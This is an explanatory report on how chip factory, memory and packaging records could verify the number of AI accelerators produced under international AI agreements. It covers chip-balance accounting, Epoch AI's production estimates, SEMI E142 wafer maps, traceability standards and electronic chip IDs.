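# Factory and packaging records as evidence of how many AI chips are made

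## What a chip balance needs to know about production

AI accelerators are processors designed for training and running large AI models. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on controlling this hardware, which would require a government or an inspectorate to know how much of it exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight such proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking.

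Outsiders currently estimate production from company accounts and analysts' reports. Chip factories, memory makers and packaging firms have much more detailed information. They log each wafer, die and finished package to find defects and raise their yield, the share of parts that pass testing. Those logs could perhaps replace the outside estimates in a verified count of the world's AI chips, depending on what the count needs from them.

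### The account

A chip balance is a stock account. For one country over one period, it takes this form:

*expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses − retirements*

Losses are chips that accidents destroy, and retirements are chips that owners scrap. Inspectors compare the expected stock with the chips they find. If they find fewer, someone has to explain the difference.

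The production entry in a chip balance counts newly made chips, so an error in it causes an equal error in the expected stock. If factories leave chips out of their production records, an owner can hide that many chips and the account will still balance. For example, a country that starts the year with 1,000,000 accelerators, makes 500,000, exports 200,000 and scraps 50,000 should hold 1,250,000. If the production record contains only 450,000 new chips, inspectors will expect 1,200,000, and 50,000 chips can sit in an undeclared building. A more careful count at the declared sites would not reveal them, because every chip at those sites is already in the account.

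Overstating production also does harm, because chips that never existed then appear to be missing, and an honest country has to account for them. Random errors in the entries partly cancel, but a record that is always too high or always too low adds its full error to the balance every year.

False exports or retirements would open the same gap, since a chip that an owner declares scrapped but keeps is a hidden chip. Those entries are easier to check, though, because one country's export should appear as another's import, and an inspector can watch a chip being shredded. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, so chips enter the balance only through production. The opening stock of the first account is also a production figure, since it is everything the factories made before the agreement minus whatever has since gone out of use.

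A newly made chip has no earlier entry in the account to compare it with, but several different companies handle the materials and parts that go into it.

### From wafer to module

Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes data on AI and its hardware. The *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components gives the order and rough timing of the main steps in making an accelerator.

The first step is wafer fabrication. A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips, on which a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) builds up circuitry layer by layer. Each wafer carries many dies, rectangles that are later cut apart. Wafers move through the plant in lots, usually of up to 25 wafers that share a lot number. For nearly all leading accelerators outside China, the foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Epoch estimates that TSMC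 has about 90 per cent of world capacity at the relevant process generations, labelled "5 nm" and below. TSMC therefore holds the first production record, which covers the lots it started, the wafers it finished and the customer they were for.

The next step is wafer test, in which fine probes touch the contacts of each die and run electrical checks while the wafer is still whole. The test produces a wafer map, a table of good and bad die positions. TSMC may do the test itself or leave it to a contract test house, in which case a second firm has the results. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, a step called dicing. A single wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch allows one to four weeks for test and dicing together.

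An accelerator's memory is made separately from its logic die. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed very close to the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They fabricate, test and stack the memory dies, keep their own records of this work, and deliver finished stacks.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks. TSMC's main process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that connects them, and then mounts the assembly on a substrate. Interposers are also made on 300 mm wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC controls almost all CoWoS capacity, although outside packagers such as ASE and Amkor also do advanced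 packaging and testing. When a package fails, the good logic die and memory in it are usually scrapped, so the number of good dies entering packaging is always somewhat larger than the number of accelerators coming out.

The packager or a test house then runs the final test on the complete unit. Next, a contract electronics maker such as Foxconn mounts the package on a circuit board with its power supply components, producing a module that is ready to go into a server.

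The company whose name is on the chip may have done none of this work. Nvidia at least carries the parts on its own books, and Epoch treats a die as part of Nvidia's unfinished stock from the moment TSMC delivers it. Google, by contrast, designs the general architecture of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). An inspector who wants to know how many TPUs have left the packaging line might therefore have to ask Broadcom instead of Google.

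The natural unit for a chip balance is a package that has passed final test. Nvidia's B200 contains two large logic dies and eight memory stacks, so a count of dies is not a count of accelerators. However, a good die that leaves the production chain before packaging is still most of what someone else would need to build an accelerator. The date of the balance also matters, because many chips are partly made on any given day. Epoch assumes that a finished accelerator reaches its buyer about ten weeks after TSMC completes the logic wafer and about eight weeks after the parts enter packaging. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia's accounts showed $8.8 billion of work in process and another $8.8 billion of finished goods, both at cost, across all its product lines.

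### How outsiders estimate production

Epoch AI released its components dataset in May 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The dataset covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, and uses a separate method for each of the three main components. As of June 2026, the change log in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* listed only that first release.

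Epoch estimates logic wafer production by taking the wafer revenue for each process generation from TSMC's quarterly reports and dividing it by an assumed price per wafer. For 3 nm wafers, the central assumption is $20,000, with a range from $17,000 to $22,000. TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $8.01 billion, which gives about 400,000 wafers, or between about 364,000 and 471,000 across the price range. Epoch then scales the result up to include other foundries, which hold roughly 10 per cent of capacity.

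Epoch AI compares its figures with those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm:

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC 3 nm revenue | 3 nm wafers, Epoch AI | 3 nm wafers, SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

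Epoch attributes the difference between the two estimates to its use of one wafer price, $20,000, for the whole year, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and process variants. If TSMC's customers paid more than that on average in some quarter, the method would count too many wafers. Agreement within 4 to 13 per cent is good for market research but less adequate for a chip balance, because over the year the estimates differ by about 93,000 wafers, enough for a few million accelerator dies.

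Most of those wafers did not carry AI chips. By Epoch's estimate, Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined, and the four took only about 10 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025. The annual figures for 3 nm wafers differ by about 8 per cent, which is proportionally almost as large as the AI share of advanced wafers that a verifier would want to isolate. Even an exact wafer total would be of limited use without a record of what was on each wafer.

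Packaging capacity is a closer guide to AI chip production, because the same four designers used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. But TSMC does not publish that capacity, so Epoch takes analysts' figures for the end of each year (35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025), draws a straight line between them, and adds up the months. The total measures capacity rather than output. In Epoch's model, the four designers used 99 per cent of capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83 per cent in the second, after TSMC expanded. The public figures cannot show whether the rest stood idle or went to other customers.

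For its memory estimate, Epoch divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's share of the world market, as estimated by the firm Counterpoint Research. SK Hynix, for example, has disclosed that HBM made up about 40 per cent of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 (DRAM is the type of memory chip that HBM stacks contain). Epoch then checks the quarterly results against published market totals of roughly $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Converting the results from dollars to a number of stacks requires a further assumption about prices.

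The number of accelerators comes from estimates of the designers' sales, not from any of these three calculations. At Epoch AI, You and colleagues divide Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chips by an estimated average selling price. AMD does not report its AI chip revenue separately in most quarters, so they estimate that as well, and they put the price of one AMD model, the MI300X, between $10,000 and $15,000. For Amazon they work mainly from the size of known data centres. For Huawei they combine the estimates of outside analysts, who disagree. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes most of the resulting 90 per cent confidence intervals as spanning a factor of about two. To convert chip counts into wafer counts, Epoch divides by the number of dies that fit on a wafer and by assumed yields, which for advanced logic dies typically run from 50 to 85 per cent.

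The supply figures can therefore be used to check the sales figures, but not to replace them. Epoch's estimates are fairly close to the comparable numbers other analysts have published. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch estimates 81,000, compared with JP Morgan's 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include some chips for other customers. This agreement supports the general scale of the estimates. It is weaker evidence about hidden production, because a batch of chips that never appeared in anyone's revenue or press coverage would be missing from all of them.

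Sales also differ from production because companies do not sell everything they make. In April 2025, new US export restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch converts that to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. At the end of that year, according to Reuters, Nvidia held around 700,000 unsold H200s. Epoch adds both groups back into its components model by hand. It could do so because Nvidia, as a listed company, must report write-downs, and because Reuters learned of the H200s.

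A large diversion of chip components can show up in public data. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, by value, went to buyers other than the four designers. Epoch links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped about seven million stacks to China that month. But Epoch cautions that the share that the tracked companies' sales don't explain can also include untracked customers, idle capacity, stock at intermediate firms and model error, which are hard to separate for a single quarter.

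### The 20.2 million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company. The remaining 4.5 million are listed under "China" (1.12 million) and "other" (3.36 million).

Epoch usually reports totals in H100-equivalents, so these figures are almost certainly not counts of physical chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that it divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Elsewhere Epoch AI puts all sales to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million, a quarter of the world total. The paper's figure for China also suggests that the unit is not physical chips.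 You et al. estimate that Huawei alone produced about 450,000 accelerators in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.25 million physical chips exceed the paper's entire figure for China, but they equal only about 0.71 million H100-equivalents.

A chip balance has to match physical objects, so it matters whether a production figure is a count of chips or a total in H100-equivalents. An inspector in a data centre can count modules and read serial numbers. To use a total in H100-equivalents, the inspector would first need to know how many chips of each model it included.

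The 15.7 million chips were "traced" through reasonable estimates of who bought them, not by following individual chips to their destinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data describes how Epoch allocates Nvidia's sales among the big cloud companies. Nvidia has said that around half of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have published estimates of how that half divides between Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others, and Epoch adjusts these estimates for each company's capital spending. For instance, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11 to about 13 per cent because Meta's spending had grown so quickly.

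"Untraced" chips are not necessarily missing. The Chinese portion has a known group of buyers, whom Epoch does not list individually. The "other" portion includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, national laboratories and ordinary businesses that run their own hardware. Some of those chips are in well-known buildings. Chips smuggled into China are estimated separately, and Epoch leaves them out of its ordinary Chinese total. A smuggled Nvidia chip was presumably still sold to somebody, so the ordinary figures would count it under another owner or under "other".

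Koopmanschap and Barten also use the figures to set a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. They argue that much of the 4.5 million could probably be traced with more work, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, and that the largest hidden cluster could be no bigger than that. Like a chip balance, this reasoning depends on the production figure. If 20.2 million is 5 per cent too low, the bound misses another million H100-equivalents. Epoch's total also leaves out the smaller designers and any unsold vendor stock, and it does not deduct chips that have gone out of use.

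The total, which describes the end of 2025, also goes out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Their colleague Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s, or a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

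### Three tests for a factory record

Factory records could remove most of the assumptions above. TSMC knows its wafer output without inferring it from revenue, and a packager knows how many units passed final test on a given day. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically sufficient to track every new chip from fabrication to installation, and to stop production at any plant where tracking is impossible, because so few companies are involved. Even accurate records would not settle a dispute between governments if only their owners could vouch for them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China, for example, would each confirm that the other was tracking chips honestly. They also do not assess the commercial obstacles.

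The most direct requirement of a chip balance is that the production record include every chip made, because any chip left out can disappear without the balance showing it. This is also the hardest requirement to verify from the record itself. Inspectors can check every line of a database, find no errors, and still not learn about a wafer lot that nobody entered. To detect such omissions, they need to compare the record with another quantity, such as silicon purchased, machine hours or memory stacks delivered.

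Each entry must also be authentic, meaning that it belongs to the physical chip it names. A list with the right number of entries could still include invented chips or assign one chip's number to another, so that a real accelerator went to an undeclared site while a copy of its identity stayed in the records. Checking this requires a hard-to-forge link between each database entry and its chip.

Finally, someone outside the company must be able to check the record without learning its trade secrets. Epoch has to assume wafer prices, yields, packaging capacity and each customer's share of the output, largely because the companies prefer to keep these numbers private. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, which are competitors, and its complete production log would show each of them the other's orders and yields. A foundry therefore has strong reasons not to give an inspector the full log. But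 if it provides only an annual total, the inspector has no detailed records to check that total against.

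## The chain of records from wafer to finished accelerator

A foundry's detailed log comes mostly from its manufacturing execution system (MES), the factory software that directs each lot and records every step. Packagers and memory makers run similar systems. By joining these databases, an engineer can trace a finished accelerator's logic die back to the wafer it came from and its position on that wafer. This only works if each firm's entries match those of the firm before it.

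### Inside the foundry

The record begins when the foundry releases a batch of blank wafers, called a lot, into production. Each wafer has its own code as well as the lot number, so engineers can still tell the wafers apart if the lot is later split. A wafer for an advanced chip then goes through many hundreds of steps, often returning to the same type of machine for each new layer.

At each step the MES exchanges messages with the machine. SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturing, publishes standards for these messages, the most basic being the Generic Equipment Model (GEM). In a webinar on factory automation, SEMI (2024) reported that all 300 mm wafer-fabrication machines have a GEM interface. Through it, the MES selects the machine's recipe (its instructions for that product) and starts the job. The machine reports when it starts, finishes or raises an alarm, and can attach sensor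 readings. The MES adds the step to the lot's history and uses that history to choose the next one. To process an unregistered wafer in such a plant, someone would have to load and run it by hand.

The SEMI standard for tracking wafers, E90, is still unsettled on how to record a "batch", a group of wafers that a machine processes at once. According to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026), equipment makers and factories disagree about when the software should create a batch and when it should delete it. E90 also defines a location as unoccupied only when it holds no wafers, but doesn't allow the change to "occupied" until every wafer has arrived, so a partly loaded location fits neither description. A proposed correction failed in May 2026 over minor technical errors. The dispute should not change how many wafers a foundry counts, but it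 could make the logs of two machines hard to compare minute by minute.

By the end of fabrication, the foundry's production records also show how many wafers it scrapped and at which step, but not yet how many working dies it made.

### The substrate map

Wafer test supplies that number, and from this point on the records describe individual dies. A packager needs test results that its machines can read, because the wafers may have been tested at another company. SEMI (2005) published a common format for these results, the Specification for Substrate Mapping (E142), and has revised it many times since.

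E142 uses "substrate" and "device" more broadly than most engineers would. A substrate is anything that holds parts in a known arrangement, such as a wafer, a tray, a panel, a reel of tape or a circuit board. A device is any separate electronic part, such as a bare die, a package with several dies or a complete board. The same format can therefore describe dies on a wafer, packages in a tray and finished packages on a board.

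An E142 file has three main sections. The layout section describes the grid: how many columns and rows it has, how large each device is, and whether a position contains a smaller grid of its own. The substrate section names the physical object by its type and identifier, and may add its lot number. The substrate-map section ties that object to a layout and holds the actual data in one or more overlays, each of which gives a value for every position. There are four types:

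| Overlay | What it gives for each position | Use in a chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Bin-code map | A code for the test result, such as a pass or a type of failure | Number of good and bad dies |
| Device-ID map | The part's own identifier, such as a number stored in the die or a code printed on the package | Link between the entry and the physical part |
| Transfer map | Where the part came from and where it went | Which dies went into which package |
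| Device data | Measurements, process conditions and materials | Evidence that the part went through the recorded steps |

Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Mapping*, a tutorial from a company that sells MES software, uses a wafer with 520 dies as its example. The file identifies the wafer and its lot. Its grid has 27 columns and 26 rows, and 182 of the 702 cells hold no die, presumably because most of them fall outside the wafer's round edge. Each die is about 11 mm square, much smaller than the main die of an AI accelerator. The bin-code map records each die's test result, the device-ID map records its identifier, and the transfer map records its origin and destination. The software can use these maps to display any die's genealogy, the linked records of what it came from and what it became part of.

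E142 identifies a die by five values: the substrate's type, the substrate's identifier, the layout, and the X and Y coordinates. SEMI calls this combination a virtual identifier. With it, a die can appear in the system without a number of its own. Because the identifier describes the die's location, it changes each time a machine moves the die.

When a packaging machine moves a die, the transfer map records the die's old and new positions. For example, it might show that the die at column 4, row 6 of wafer W07 went to column 2, row 3 of interposer wafer P31. Further entries show which memory stacks the machine placed beside that die and which trays they came from. After the packager cuts the interposer wafer apart, another entry records each package's place in an output tray. An engineer can follow these entries backwards to find out what is in a package.

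Sun's *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated* describes a 2020 revision of E142 that added reels of tape and circuit boards to the wafers, strips and trays the standard originally covered. The revision also let factories record the raw materials and process conditions for each device, because packaging had become more complicated and had more influence on the finished part's reliability.

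As a file format, E142 cannot establish that a set of files is complete.

### When two machines number the same die differently

These addresses work only if every machine numbers the positions in the same way, and machines on a real production line often don't. The prober, which holds a wafer under the test needles, may use its own coordinates, and these can change with the recipe. Defect-inspection files may use a third set. Assembly machines use only the E142 coordinates. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025) gives this mismatch as the reason for a new addition to E142, Document 7381.

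Suppose a wafer has eight rows of dies. The prober numbers them from the top and the assembly machine numbers them from the bottom, so the prober's row 2 is the assembly machine's row 7. Row *y* on one machine is row 9 − *y* on the other. If nobody converts the coordinates, the assembly machine will look up one die's test result and pick up a different die.

Suppose also that the wafer has 60 dies, 42 of them good. The machine will still pick up 42 dies, but if the bad ones are scattered at random, about 13 of those picked will be bad. Nearly a third of the packages would then fail final test, which would quickly expose the problem.

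A mistake that affects only the records is harder to notice. The assembly machine might pick up the correct dies while the genealogy software reads its log upside down. The packages would all work and the totals would be right, but most packages would be recorded with the history of a die from the opposite half of the wafer. Comparing the genealogy with the bin-code map could reveal the error, because about 13 working packages would appear to contain failed dies. The other 29 would look normal until someone read an identifier from the chip itself.

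The numbering problem therefore has little effect on a production total, because flipping a wafer map does not change how many good dies are on it. It does affect authenticity, because an inspector who picked an accelerator in a data centre and asked for its manufacturing history could be given another chip's history, even if no one lied.

Software can misread a wafer map in many ways. Critical Manufacturing's *CM SEMI E142 Schema* lists four settings that determine how its software reads a map: which side of the wafer faces up, how far the map is rotated, where the numbering starts, and in which directions it runs. The allowed values give 160 combinations, although some have the same effect. If a file omits these settings, the software assumes that the top side faces up, the map is not rotated, and the numbering starts at the lower left. If a prober's file starts numbering at the upper left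 but omits the setting, the software would load it without reporting an error and misread the die positions.

Even the people who maintain the standard have to watch for this. When SEMI members voted on a separate set of changes to E142 in spring 2026, an engineer from the equipment maker Besi pointed out that the vertical axis in one figure was off by one position. SEMI's *Record of Line-item Letter Ballot Review by TC Chapter for Procedural Review* (2026) records the comment and that the committee took no further action on it.

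Document 7381 would define a common way to convert other coordinates to E142 coordinates and back, at first only for wafers. SEMI planned to vote on it by July 2025 and approve it that October, but the work took longer. *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) gave new voting dates of 19 August to 18 September 2026, and SEMI (2026) scheduled a committee meeting on 14 October to consider the result. Approval would give factories a shared method, but each would still have to find out how its probers number the dies.

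### From one firm's database to the next

Coordinates can go wrong inside a single factory, but a chip's history usually also crosses several companies. The main handovers are these:

| Stage | Whose database covers it | What goes to the next firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Finished wafers, with lot and wafer numbers |
| Wafer test | Foundry or contract test house | Tested wafers or cut dies, with wafer maps |
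| Memory production | Memory maker | Finished stacks, with the maker's own identifiers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC or an outside packager | Assembled packages, with transfer maps |
| Final test | Packager or test house | Passing packages, with test results and shipping records |
| Module assembly | Contract electronics maker | Modules, with serial numbers |

When TSMC both makes and packages the logic dies, the wafer and packaging records are easier to join because they come from one company, but there is one less chance to compare two firms' figures. The memory stacks come from a different company whether or not TSMC does the packaging.

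Dave Huntley of the software company PDF Solutions leads SEMI's work on tracing individual devices. His *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* distinguishes traceability inside one factory from traceability between firms. E142 is mainly used inside one factory, but a packager can also use it to link each shipped package's parts list to the items its suppliers delivered, provided both sides identify those items the same way.

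SEMI's T23 standard (SEMI, 2019; revised 2020) sets minimum requirements for identifying a single device from its manufacture to its use in a finished system, and it covers packages with several chips. According to Huntley's article for SEMI, chip buyers wanted a standard they could cite in a purchase order. The supplier marks each device with an identifier it never reuses. The customer checks that the identifier is readable and matches the shipping information, and rejects the device if either check fails.

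The T23 identifier deliberately contains very little information, so that a stranger cannot learn from it what the device is, which lot it came from or how many devices the supplier shipped. A customer who wants those details has to ask the manufacturer, under a business agreement and usually a confidentiality agreement.

Huntley gives the example of a package that fails after delivery. The chip designer sends its identifier to the packager, which returns a manufacturing report and the identifiers of the dies inside. The designer then sends the die identifiers to the foundries that made the dies. The foundries reply directly to the designer, because the packager may not know what each die does and the designer may want to keep that information from it.

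No company in this arrangement needs to hold the full history of every chip. The packager knows which numbered dies it put in a package, the foundry knows how it made them, and the designer can request reports from both. To get that full history, an inspector would need either the designer's help or a right of access at each firm. SEMI acknowledges that companies' unwillingness to share device information has held back tracing across the whole supply chain.

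Under T23, a company must make a private request to learn more. With Document 6504, SEMI set out to add a shared record of who had held and owned each item. The project began in April 2019 with the stated aim of preventing counterfeits, according to SEMI's *Traceability NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025). SEMI later put the draft on hold to consult an industry group on the security of connected devices. According to SEMI's *Traceability NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2023), that group accepted the idea and agreed that SEMI should develop it, so SEMI resumed work.

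The draft appears to have become a finished standard. By early 2024, Document 6504 was titled "Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology". The same task force later submitted a document with that title under a new number, 7234. The committee passed it by seven votes to none in June 2025, according to SEMI's minutes, and SEMI (2025) published it that September as standard T26.

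A distributed ledger is a database that several parties share, designed so that nobody can change an old entry without the others noticing. T26 defines the entries that companies should make in such a ledger as items move between them, from the supply of blank wafers through fabrication, test and packaging to distribution. SEMI lists compliance with export rules among T26's possible uses. Of the standards described here, T26 comes closest to what a chip balance needs, because it would record handovers among several firms in one place.

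However, SEMI's standards are voluntary, so the publication of T26 doesn't show that any maker of AI chips uses it. A ledger also protects only the entries that someone has made. If two firms exchange a tray of dies and neither records the exchange, the ledger will still be consistent. Because T26 covers movements between members of the supply chain, a ledger that follows it may contain less detail about a company that does several steps itself, as TSMC does.

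Companies also object to the kind of search an inspector would want to make. In October 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, argued that a traceability framework drafted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrongly treated a company's suppliers as part of one integrated system, when they work independently. It said that storing sensitive information centrally would be "a non-starter for companies", and that a shared system should hold links to each company's data and leave the data where they are.

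The association also asked for limits on who could search such a system, how often and for what purpose. It was particularly concerned about bulk searches that would reveal a company's sales volume, suppliers and customers. A request for records of every accelerator a company made in one year would be such a search. Firms already supply the history of a single faulty chip under confidentiality agreements, but a production count requires the history of every chip, or at least a total that someone has checked against those histories.

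### One lot of 1,500 positions

In an invented example, a foundry starts one lot of 25 wafers, each with positions for 60 logic dies. Each finished accelerator will contain one of these dies and five memory stacks.

| What happens | Positions lost | Positions left | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry starts 25 wafers with 60 positions each | – | 1,500 | Lot record in the foundry's MES |
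| Foundry scraps two wafers | 120 | 1,380 | Step history of those wafers |
| Dies fail wafer test | 414 | 966 | Bin-code maps |
| Packager loses units during assembly | 48 | 918 | Packager's MES and transfer maps |
| Packages fail final test | 18 | 900 | Final test log |

The packager ships the remaining 900. Each of the original positions now has exactly one outcome:

*120 + 414 + 48 + 18 + 900 = 1,500*

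The sum is useful because its parts come from different records. If the packager reported 940 incoming dies instead of 966, the foundry's figure would not match, and someone would have to account for the other 26. They might be in transit or in a storeroom, or an operator might have scanned a tray twice. The total would not show which, but the wafer maps and transfer maps would narrow the search to particular dies.

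The memory maker's delivery records provide a more independent check. The packager began 966 assemblies, so it should have used 966 × 5 = 4,830 memory stacks. Of these, 4,500 are in the packages it shipped, 240 in the 48 units lost during assembly, and 90 in the 18 packages that failed final test. If the memory maker delivered 5,000 stacks for this product, the packager should have 170 left, minus any it rejected on arrival.

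This calculation assumes that the packager had already attached the memory to all 48 lost units. If it lost all of them before that step, it would have used only 918 × 5 = 4,590 stacks. The difference of 240 stacks is enough for another 48 accelerators. An inspector would therefore need to know at which step each unit was lost, which should be recorded in the packager's MES but can't be worked out from an annual total.

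If a company that both makes and packages the dies left the whole lot out of its records, its own figures would still agree, because the wafers, failed dies and packages would all be missing. But the memory maker would have delivered 4,830 stacks with no recorded use. To hide the lot, the company would need a false explanation for those stacks, the memory maker's cooperation, or memory from another source.

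An old stockpile of memory could be such a source. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China in December 2024, which would be enough for 1.4 million accelerators with five stacks each, if the stacks were of a suitable type. The comparison would work best if inspectors knew how much memory was already in storage when the accounts began. They would also need the parts list for every model, since the number of stacks and logic dies varies.

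Suppliers' delivery records for other parts could provide similar comparisons, since each package needs a substrate and space on an interposer wafer. These comparisons are most informative when the supplier has no stake in the accelerator count and sells few of the same parts for other products.

### Why factories keep these records, and where they fall short

The factories in this example would keep most of these records even if no government asked for them. Without wafer maps, the packager could not tell the good dies from the bad. If it assembled all 1,380 tested dies, the 414 bad ones would ruin 2,070 good memory stacks. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E142* notes that a machine can require a substrate map before it starts a process. A missing map can therefore stop production as well as leave a gap in the production history.

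Customers also want accurate histories. Siemens' *Single device tracking for semiconductors* describes customers who want to know the exact conditions that every device went through. Strict rules require manufacturers in the car industry to trace components throughout their life, according to UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023). In an example from UTAC, which packages and tests chips for other companies, engineers investigating a faulty electronic control unit first find out whether one chip caused the fault, and can then use its identifier to look up how it was made. A factory with false records would have trouble finding the cause of its own defects.

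Engineers keep these records to solve engineering problems, which makes the records better evidence than a form that a company fills in once a year for a regulator. To deceive an inspector, a company would have to corrupt data that its own engineers rely on, or maintain a second set consistent with the first. But some of the engineers' record-keeping habits make it harder to count chips.

Retesting can change a device's result and add another result to the log. SEMI's webinar describes test floors where operators retest devices within a lot, at the end of a lot or on the following day. If the packager tested 50 of the 918 packages twice, its log would contain 968 results, and an inspector who counted results instead of devices would overcount the packages by 50.

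Engineers may also change a die's classification after the test. In Critical Manufacturing's software, a user can edit bin codes one at a time, convert them by rule, or change many at once with a mask. The MES counts only passing dies in a wafer's quantity, and someone has to update that quantity by hand after an edit. If engineers decided that 20 of the 414 failed dies were usable, the wafer maps would show 986 good dies while the inventory figure stayed at 966 until the update, even though nobody had falsified a record. The software can keep earlier versions of a map, so an inspector could reconstruct the change, but would have to know which version the factory had used for which purpose.

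A foundry can also split a lot, for example by sending 15 of its 25 wafers ahead and holding back ten for an extra measurement. Each group then gets its own lot number. Someone adding up the wafers would count 50 if they included the original lot and both new ones, or miss ten or 15 if they overlooked one of the new lots. The factory's manufacturing execution system (MES) should link the new lots to the old one, but the Semiconductor Industry Association wants manufacturers to be able to keep their records of splitting and modifying material private.

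Some dies leave production without becoming products. Engineers take wafers and packages for experiments, customer samples and failure analysis, and other wafers are scrapped. The two scrapped wafers in the example would contain about 84 good dies if they had the same yield as the others, and a scrap entry in the MES does not prove that anyone destroyed them. A chip balance needs a separate line for each of these exits, and some physical evidence for the larger ones.

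Good dies can also wait in storage. The foundry might finish all 966 in November, and the packager might assemble 600 by the end of December and the rest in March. A count of finished packages would correctly leave the other 366 out of that year's production. But unless the account also listed bare dies in stock, nobody would notice if some of them disappeared before March.

The records are probably weakest where people enter data by hand. SEMI's webinar lists heavy manual work, a wide variety of products and small automation budgets among the features that distinguish packaging and test from wafer fabrication. Custodio, dela Fuente and Abug (2025), in *DTT*, describe the problem at an Ampleon plant in the Philippines. For products without a barcode, operators had to type in an entry for each device at final test, which was manageable only for small volumes. An accelerator package costs enough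 to justify automatic reading at every step, so packagers of AI chips may well do better. An inspector would still want to know which entries were typed by hand.

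## Identifiers and keys burned into chips

Even if machines made every entry, an inspector would still have to match each entry to a chip. The positions in a substrate map change whenever a machine moves a die, so an inspector who relies on them has to trust every transfer map. Many chip makers therefore also write a permanent number, usually called an electronic chip ID (ECID), into each die. An inspector can use the ECID of an accelerator's logic die to look up directly which wafer the die came from. Some newer chips also contain a secret key, which makes their identity much harder to copy.

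### Writing the number

One-time-programmable memory holds the ECID. In a common version, each bit is an eFuse, a tiny conducting link that a test machine can break with a pulse of current but cannot repair. If an intact fuse counts as 0 and a blown one as 1, 64 fuses can store a 64-bit number and keep it without power.

Each fuse bit can change only from 0 to 1. For example, a wafer number of 7 is 000111 in binary. Blowing one more fuse could turn it into 001111 (15), but nothing could turn it into 000110 (6) by blowing fuses. The blogger nacicankaya concludes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an attacker with electrical access could corrupt an ECID but not change it to an arbitrary value. Setting an arbitrary value would require stripping the package off the die, rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackaging the die, which would be very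 hard to do for thousands of accelerators.

A blank die will accept any ID, including one that another die already has, so chip designers lock the fuses after programming. *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs* (Law, 2017) describes a product that lets a designer lock the ID against further writing but leave it readable, and make other locations, such as those holding secret keys, unreadable. The product also has room for a hash of the ID, a fixed-length value that is computed from the ID and changes if the ID changes. The hash would no longer match if someone blew an extra fuse in the wafer number, but it would still match if someone copied both the ID and the hash into a blank chip.

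Some fuses are left unblown for later use. NVIDIA's diagnostic software can blow fuses in Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) after they are sold, to switch off faulty memory channels.

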